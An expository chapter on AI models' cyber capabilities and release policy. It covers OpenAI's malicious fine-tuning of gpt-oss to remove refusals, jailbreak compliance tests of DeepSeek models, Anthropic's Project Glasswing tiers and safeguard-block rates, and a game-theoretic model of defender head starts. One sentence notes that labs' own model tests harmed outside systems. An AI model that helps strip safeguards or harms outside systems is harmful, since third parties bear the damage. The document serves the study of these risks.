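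*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) put all these options on one scale. Irene Solaiman had led OpenAI's GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Stronger versions over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
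| Cloud or API | Requests from their own programs, which the developer can track | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | BLOOM |

Levels further down the table make outside research and audits easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman did not recommend a single level. She worried about concentrated power as well as misuse, and found that large companies had moved towards closed release since GPT-2. Developers do not always end up at the level they chose. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

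### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release wanted critics to say what an open model added to the tools attackers already had. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk, meaning the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. Its six steps for estimating marginal risk are to name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

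When they applied the steps to automated vulnerability detection in February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had Metasploit and programs that feed software random input until it crashes, and there was no known case of criminals using an open model to find flaws. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or an attacker. For structured access to work in security, the developer therefore has to find out who its users are as well as set rules about what they may ask.

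Kapoor and colleagues presented their low estimate as preliminary and stated its two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. In the same year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered restricting open weights but recommended against it, preferring that the government monitor the models and build the capacity to respond (NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out the options).

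If many developers judge their releases only by marginal risk, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model can exploit 10 of 100 test flaws, and every developer agrees to release nothing that adds more than 3 to the best existing score. If ten releases in a row each add 3, open models can exploit 40 of the flaws without anyone having broken the rule. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well.

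De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that such limits should apply to particular abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, rather than to whole models. His evidence that open models had become dangerous was thin, relying on DeepSeek-R1's score of over 90% on a multiple-choice test of attack knowledge. He made a stronger case that most of the safeguards in the EU's draft code of practice, such as monitoring and limits on use, stop working once people have the weights.

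### OpenAI's misuse test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Earlier developers had mostly tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests. Those tests reveal little about what an attacker can do after retraining the model, so before the release OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

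They imagined an adversary with good technical staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough of either to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. For the cyber version, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with hacking tools installed and could search the web, except for sites that held the answers.

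The extra training hardly helped. On professional-level challenges, the tuned model's gain over the original was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. The models were also tested on carrying out an intrusion from start to finish in five simulated networks, and all of them, including o3, scored zero without hints. By extrapolation, gpt-oss would have needed 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

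OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, but it compared the model with fewer rivals in cyber than in biology, the other field tested. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though on most tests at least one of the three came close to the version OpenAI released. In cyber, they compared gpt-oss only with o3. The lower score of gpt-oss limits how dangerous it was, but does not show that attackers already had an equivalent, because OpenAI could cut off an attacker who used o3.

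The test also did not fully measure the worst case it was named for. The training set contained no real zero-days, and the software around the model was basic. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results on them. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early. Better software around the model can compensate for some of these weaknesses, and anyone can build it years after the release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also warn that a series of small steps could make open models dangerously capable, as in the example of the ten releases.

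### DeepSeek and requests that a model should refuse

That autumn the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests comparing three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with gpt-oss and closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of cases and the American models in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic. The requests included help with phishing and steps for making malware.

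This difference matters most when people use a downloaded model without modifying it. A capable attacker could remove the refusals from gpt-oss too, as OpenAI had just shown, which would largely close the gap. The DeepSeek models were also weaker at security tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of security exercises, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74%.

CAISI had an interest in the result. The Trump administration had ordered tests of Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the findings to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also lists cost and censorship among its headline findings. But the gap in compliance is too wide for a hostile choice of questions to explain. Poor refusals had not deterred users, as downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by more than 1,000% since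 January.

### Free tools for defenders, and HexStrike AI

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real programs into which the organisers had inserted 70 flaws. Together they found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 a task.

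Lbath and colleagues class the planted flaws as benchmark evidence only, since somebody chose and built them for a test. The 18 real flaws are few, but they are stronger evidence. DARPA released four of the systems as open source at once and said the other three would follow, so that volunteer maintainers could use them without buying a licence, but it reported the real flaws privately to maintainers. Attackers could also download the systems, which prove a flaw by triggering it, usually with a crash, and then write a patch. Turning a crash into a break-in still took further work.

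Muhammad Osama, a security researcher, published HexStrike AI free on GitHub in 2025. It is an agent framework that connects a language model such as Claude or GPT to more than 150 existing hacking programs. Osama said he had made it for defenders and that it came with no zero-day exploits.

On 26 August 2025 the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage remote access. A week later the security firm Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to exploit those flaws with HexStrike AI. Some claimed to have succeeded, and some offered to sell access to vulnerable machines.

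The forum posts and attacks on NetScaler are documented, but nobody publicly established that HexStrike AI had carried out any of the attacks. Citrix had already seen attackers exploit one of the flaws when it announced the patch, so at least those attacks did not depend on what forum users did afterwards. Check Point's suggestion that the tool could cut exploitation time from days to under ten minutes was a projection, and forum sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. The episode does show that criminals took an interest in a free framework within days of a major disclosure.

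### What people believed in early 2026

Until the summer of 2025, the laboratories' own tests supported a fairly relaxed view of the risk. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still far less capable than expert attackers and struggled to complete an operation from start to finish. But Google's Big Sleep had already found zero-days in real code in 2024, and Lbath and colleagues later concluded that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human intervention. Within months, open-weight models had caught up at finding and confirming flaws.

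In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the credentials Claude listed as stolen did not work. Other researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little to verify the report. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could find and ban the group's accounts.

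On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity under its own risk rules. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the classification a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Six months earlier OpenAI had judged all the models it tested to be meaningfully below that level. The company still sold GPT-5.3-Codex widely, with added monitoring, and began a trial in which security professionals who proved their identity could use it with fewer restrictions.

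## April to September 2026: the strongest models go to selected defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a draft post that had already leaked through a misconfigured publishing system and warned of coming models able to exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, so any developer that builds a good enough programming model may also give it these skills.

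Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations instead of selling it to the public. Most of them build or maintain widely used software. The aim was a defender head start, a period in which selected defenders can use a model that attackers cannot. Glasswing's partners could use the time to find and repair flaws, protection that OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 could not offer.

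### What the model could do

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), claims that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video library FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

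Outsiders could check little of this at first, because publishing the details would have exposed unpatched software. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, however, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) identified what appeared to be the fix for the OpenBSD flaw, dated 25 March, in the project's public records. The surrounding code was indeed about 27 years old.

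Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws worried Anthropic more than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit, then join these into a complete attack. In one internal test, which Willison quotes, Anthropic had its models attack flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Because the flaws were already patched, the exploits mainly threaten people who are slow to update.

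The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, independently evaluated Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where an intruder must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

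The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it access to the network. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once inside, but they could not say how it would do against good defences. The model also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

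### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It was to report publicly within 90 days on what the partners had learned and fixed.

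Anthropic also searched open-source software itself, and published hashes to back up its claims without telling attackers where to look. Suppose the model finds the flaw in the image library. Anthropic records the flaw's details in a file, including its location, its severity and the steps that reproduce it. It then runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, and changing one letter of the file produces a different string. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic releases the file, and anyone can apply the formula and check that the strings match.

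A match proves that Anthropic had written down the flaw by the time the hash appeared, but not that the flaw was serious. The dates in the public ledger come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so they are weaker evidence of who found a flaw first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company marks withdrawn findings as withdrawn and never removes a hash, which makes it harder to drop mistaken claims quietly.

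Anthropic's terms were close to Project Zero's. Developers had 90 days to fix a flaw, with a possible 14-day extension, or seven days if the flaw was already under attack. After a patch, Anthropic would generally wait 45 days before publishing full technical details, compared with Project Zero's 30. Patrick Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained that the policy was unclear, because elsewhere in it Anthropic promised details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first. The two passages are compatible if that promise covers only a basic notice and the 45-day wait applies to the full analysis, but the policy did not state this.

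On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before gaining access. The expansion brought in organisations from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

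### Where the findings piled up

When the model finds a possible flaw in open-source code, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the maintainers receive a report, with a candidate patch if Anthropic has one. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

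Anthropic published its first detailed counts on 22 May in a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It has since kept a running count on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May: flaws rated high or critical | 2 November: all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a flaw | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| People check it | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
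| Maintainers receive a report | 530 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers produce a patch | 75 | 629 |

The May column uses the model's own severity ratings, which were often too high. About 91% of the findings that people checked were real, but only 62% were high or critical in severity. The November column covers every severity and includes findings from other Claude models, so comparing the two columns doesn't show whether patching sped up.

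By November about 28,000 candidates had received neither an outside check nor a direct report, though many may be duplicates or false alarms. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that nobody intends to fix, and Anthropic says others went unreported for lack of capacity. Another 3,225 reports in the November total went out without the outside check.

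Anthropic says human checking limits the whole process, but hiring more checkers would mostly move the backlog to maintainers. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched only 629 flaws, as far as Anthropic knew. In May, several had told the company they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to report more slowly. The May report gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

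Organisations that own their code and pay people to repair it did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The head start was therefore worth most to organisations that already had engineers to fix the flaws, while the volunteers behind the image library would have received more reports to work through.

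The totals for Glasswing's partners are much larger and harder to check. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, based on Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times higher. All these figures come from Anthropic and count flaws found. The harm prevented depends on how many of those flaws the partners fixed, and how many of them attackers would otherwise have used.

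### The deadline falls to 30 days

On 16 November Anthropic announced that it would shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The new terms apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. It will also wait only 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. Project Zero will shorten its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

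Anthropic's reason is that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw no longer stays secret for months. Its own ledger offers some support for this, since Garrity noticed several flaws in it that maintainers seem to have patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found these flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else. In one case, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived.

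Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, objected that shorter deadlines put more pressure on people who already cannot keep up. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes him warning that maintainers are "just going to burn out and give up".

Both sides have a point, because in the toy calculation rediscovery shortened the best deadline and overloaded maintainers lengthened it, and both were happening in 2026. Anthropic is betting that rediscovery matters more. It may extend the new deadline too, since in November it was giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day limit. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no such deadline, and under it OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only after the vendor or maintainer agrees.

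### Two versions of one model

In June Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it had admitted to Glasswing. That month it released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked "dual-use" security work, which can serve attack as well as defence. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, which allowed such work.

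In August the company made Mythos 5 available through products in which the model works in the background and the customer receives only a result, such as a suggested patch (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers can't prompt the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Claude Security works this way for code that the customer owns. The protection depends partly on enforcing the ownership rule, because anyone can copy an open-source library and a list of its flaws would also help an attacker.

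OpenAI had begun its own checks in February with the trial for GPT-5.3-Codex. It later offered GPT-5.5 in three versions: a default one, one with fewer restrictions for verified defenders in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and a still more permissive one called GPT-5.5-Cyber. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing, and has tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity and intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could do for security in general. In September it released GPT-6 Astra but opened the model's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

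Anthropic merged Glasswing and its separate verification scheme into three tiers in October. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's two restricted levels for GPT-5.5. The details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and, for OpenAI's account rules, from SecurityBrief UK.

| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Monitoring and account rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Malware analysis, code review, checking of patches | Blocks remain on requests that could support real harm |
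| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with specialised, authorised work | The most permissive answers | Stricter verification and monitoring; stronger login security |
| Anthropic: Defense | Security teams, maintainers, individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Data retention to detect misuse; API keys replaced weekly |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations that test security by staging attacks | Authorised break-ins and exploit development | Also background checks and controlled devices; at most 75 users |
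| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The highest-risk testing | Also review with the US government; at most 25 users |

Anthropic compared the access tiers on ten simulated operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without verification, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The safeguards clearly separate the tiers, but the figures don't measure how well they resist attempts to trick them or how often they block honest work. Much also depends on vetting, because an approved red team gets a model that will carry out most of an attack.

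### Who chooses, and who waits

Some people suspected that Anthropic was restricting the model partly to advertise it. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release creates publicity, but he thought the caution was justified. He cited maintainers such as Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, who said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from obviously wrong to real. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a different doubt, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch did not cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so its launch is weak evidence of what an unrestricted release would have done. The comparison is stronger evidence against a long head start, because a second developer had a model in the same class by mid-May.

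A harder complaint to answer is that a private company decided whose software to protect first. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect makes sense for shared components, since one repair helps everyone downstream. But the same rule puts a program used by a few small hospitals last, even if an attack on it would be disastrous for those hospitals. At first, the partners' agreements kept their findings confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes criticism that this left smaller organisations exposed, and in May Anthropic allowed partners to share findings with outsiders. The company said the partners had wanted confidentiality. According to Quartz, they feared publicity about their role would make them targets.

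Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such projects, much as Shevlane had proposed for access decisions in general. So far, it has reviewed applicants for the top tier with the US government, which adds a public check for Americans but gives other countries no say. In June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them about two and a half weeks later with a warning that they could return, as *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports. A foreign hospital or power company that relies on such a model to find flaws in its software can therefore lose access because of a US government decision.

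From the start, small maintainers could apply for access through a separate open-source programme, and since October individuals have been able to apply for the Defense tier with an identity document. For many maintainers, lack of time is a bigger problem than lack of access. The $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August provides Claude credits, which can help an organisation write and test patches but don't pay volunteers to review them.

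Vetting also fails if someone steals an approved account, because the thief gets its permissions. To limit how long a stolen API key works, Anthropic makes members replace these keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the Defense tier requires phishing-resistant login and bans long-lived keys. Monitoring can catch a thief who still gets in, but organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it within the programme, so the company has less data to examine. Restricting customers is not enough by itself, because in 2026 the laboratories' own tests of their models also harmed outside systems.

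## How long should defenders have a model before everyone else? A mathematical model

The longer a laboratory reserves a model for selected defenders, the more flaws they can repair with it, but the longer everyone else has to do without it. Landolt and colleagues try to calculate how long this head start should last by modelling the decision as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker.

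The laboratory moves first by choosing a window *W*, the number of rounds for which it keeps its new model from the attacker. A round is seven days, and the game lasts 48 rounds, or about eleven months. The laboratory has three policies to choose from:

- Public release (*W* = 0): both sides get the new model at once.
- Pre-release (*W* from 1 to 48): the defender gets the new model at once, and the attacker gets it after *W* rounds.
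- Embargo: neither side gets the new model, and both keep using the previous one.

The defender and the attacker then respond as well as they can, as the vendor does in Arora, Telang and Xu's model.

### The race over each flaw

The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch has shipped, the attacker can also get an exploit by patch diffing, without having found the flaw. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. A side's chance of success depends on which model it has, and if it fails, it can try again in the next round.

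| Step | Chance per round with Claude Opus 4.6 | Chance per round with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write a patch (defender) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch (defender) | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Ship the patch (defender) | 1 | 1 |
| Write an exploit (attacker) | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit (attacker) | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The chance of writing an exploit nearly doubles from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, while the chance of writing a patch rises by less than a third.

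An attacker who has an exploit can use it in every remaining round. Each use does 1 unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more users install it. The share of systems with the patch is

coverage = min(1, 0.11 × rounds since the patch shipped)

This means 11% of systems are safe one week after the patch ships, 55% after five weeks, and all after just over nine weeks.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards. They work out each side's best move in the last round, use that to find the best moves in the round before, and continue back to the start. They repeat this for every possible window and compare the results.

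### An example with Mythos Preview

A step with a success chance of *p* per round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the averages for one flaw are:

defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds to ship a patch

attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds to have an exploit

The attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds, so on average the patch ships first.

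Individual races vary a lot, because any step may succeed on the first attempt or fail for months. The last column below gives the chance that the patch ships before the exploit is ready. It follows from the same rates, assuming that both sides work on a single flaw without a break and that the pre-release window outlasts the race.

| Policy | Defender's model | Attacker's model | Average rounds to ship a patch | Average rounds to an exploit | Chance that the patch is first |
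|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 | 25% |
| Embargo | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 38% |
| Pre-release | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 49% |

Giving defenders the model before its public release nearly doubles their chance of shipping a patch before the attacker has an exploit, but they still fail to do so in about half of all races.

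Users also remain exposed when the patch ships first. At the average speeds, the exploit is ready 1.5 rounds after the patch, when only 17% of systems have installed it, and the attacker can keep attacking the rest for weeks. The total damage would equal that of 3.1 weeks of attacks on completely unpatched systems, compared with 7.6 weeks under public release. An attacker who has not found the flaw can use patch diffing, which takes 1/0.17 ≈ 5.9 rounds with Opus 4.6, and about a third of systems are still unpatched by then.

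### The laboratory's payoff and the best window

The laboratory chooses the policy with the highest payoff:

payoff = −(damage to users) − 0.05 × (steps the defender attempts) − 0.05 × (rounds of withholding)

Each step costs the defender money because it involves running a model. In each round that the laboratory withholds the model, it gives up the benefits of releasing it. The laboratory withholds the model for 0 rounds under public release, *W* rounds under pre-release and all 48 under an embargo. The damage and the cost of the defender's steps determine what Landolt and colleagues call defender welfare.

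For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best policy is a pre-release window of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises defender welfare by 3.48, roughly the damage from three and a half weeks of attacks on unpatched systems. The delay reduces the laboratory's payoff by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, but the payoff is still about 2.3 higher than under public release. An embargo carries twice the delay penalty and gives the defender no advantage over the attacker.

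With only one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds. The defender works on one flaw at a time and needs an average of 10.2 rounds to patch one and 20.3 to patch two. Each window is therefore slightly longer than the average time needed to ship all the patches.

Landolt and colleagues' main conclusion is that defender welfare depends on how much better the defender's model is than the attacker's. When they gave both sides the same model, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 across five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while defender welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When they gave Mythos Preview to the defender and left the attacker with Opus 4.6, defender welfare rose to −9.47. They explain that better models speed up both sides but not the installation of patches, so an attacker who is ready sooner has longer to attack unpatched systems. On this view, releasing a better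 model to everyone doesn't protect users, however good it is at writing patches.

Attacks may also rise because exploit writing improves faster than patch writing. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender ships a patch after 34.7 rounds on average, while the attacker needs 39.3 to write an exploit. The attacker does not take the lead until Claude Opus 4.5, and its lead with Mythos Preview is twice its lead with Opus 4.6. If both skills had improved by the same proportion from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the attacker would have needed about 8.8 rounds instead of 7.1, and its lead would have stayed almost the same. A future model that improves mainly at writing and testing patches could therefore help defenders even if everyone gets it at once.

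Landolt and colleagues tested whether errors in the rates would change the decision. For each new model, they drew 150 random sets of rates around their estimates and solved the game again for each set, with a single software flaw.

| New model | Attacker's model during the window | Draws in which pre-release is best | Median window | Attacks averted, compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
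| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 rounds | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | 85% | 19 rounds | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 rounds | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 rounds | 23% |

For every model, pre-release was best in 80% to 95% of draws, but how long it should last was much less certain. For o4-mini, the middle 80% of window lengths ran from 8 to 36 rounds.

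### How far to trust the 24 rounds

Nobody has measured how often an attacker with a given model completes a step in a week, so the rates in the game are estimates by language models. Landolt and colleagues provided GPT-5.1 with benchmark results and developers' reports on their own models. They had it answer as five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and averaged the answers.

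Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested this method by hiding one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. The estimates correlated strongly with the true scores (0.91 to 0.98), but the panellists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, a large test of exploiting real flaws, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was stronger than any the panel had seen. Mythos Preview is in that position among the five models in the game. Weekly success in real attacks is also harder to estimate than a benchmark score, because there are no comparable results to work from.

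The random draws don't remove this doubt. Their spread comes from disagreement among the five panellists. Since all five are the same model, they may share an error that the spread doesn't show. The 80% to 95% figure means that pre-release is best if the panel is roughly right.

The installation rate is probably too high. Landolt and colleagues assume that every system has the patch after 63 days, but that is the average time software companies took to fix a flaw in Edgescan's *2025 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2025), so some fixes took longer. The report covers organisations that Edgescan, a security company, tests. If coverage grows in a straight line, as in the game, an average of 63 days means full coverage after 126 days, which is a rate of about 0.056 instead of 0.11. Other industries are slower, and construction firms took 104 days, according to Help Net Security's *Download*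 (2025).

The defender in the game also has advantages that real defenders lack. Each side always sees the other's progress, so the defender knows which flaw is most urgent. Landolt and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the protection comes from the gap between the models. Still, a defender who knows where to use the better model will probably gain more from a head start than one who has to guess. The defender in the game also ships every tested patch within a week, while many real maintainers have a backlog of reports.

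Another simplification is that the game is zero-sum, which exaggerates the harm. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so it tries to do as much damage as possible and ignores the cost of attacking. Real criminals want money and would skip many of these attacks, so the damage in the game is an upper limit for the assumed rates.

The length of the window depends heavily on two choices that no data settle. One is the number of flaws. Going from one flaw to two doubles the window, and the calculation becomes too large beyond three, but Anthropic's models have proposed tens of thousands. Real defenders can work on many flaws at once, so the window would not keep growing in proportion, but the game can't show how long it should be. The other choice is the laboratory's cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 from a range in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole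 game. For Mythos Preview, pre-release remained the best policy at every cost they examined, but its length changed with the cost.

The game leaves out laboratories' most common policy, which is to sell access to everyone and rely on safeguards to stop attackers. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. If those safeguards work, a laboratory can keep much of the gap without making other customers wait. The results support pre-release over an unrestricted release or an embargo, but they do not show how it compares with a general release with good safeguards.

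### When a rival releases a comparable model

The attacker in the game stays on the older model until the laboratory ends the window. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, but a simple version needs only one more number. Suppose that a rival releases an equally capable model, which attackers can use freely, after *R* rounds. Then

head start = min(*W*, *R*)

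Once the rival has released its model, keeping the first model private no longer holds attackers back, but defenders outside the programme still can't use it and the laboratory still loses from the delay.

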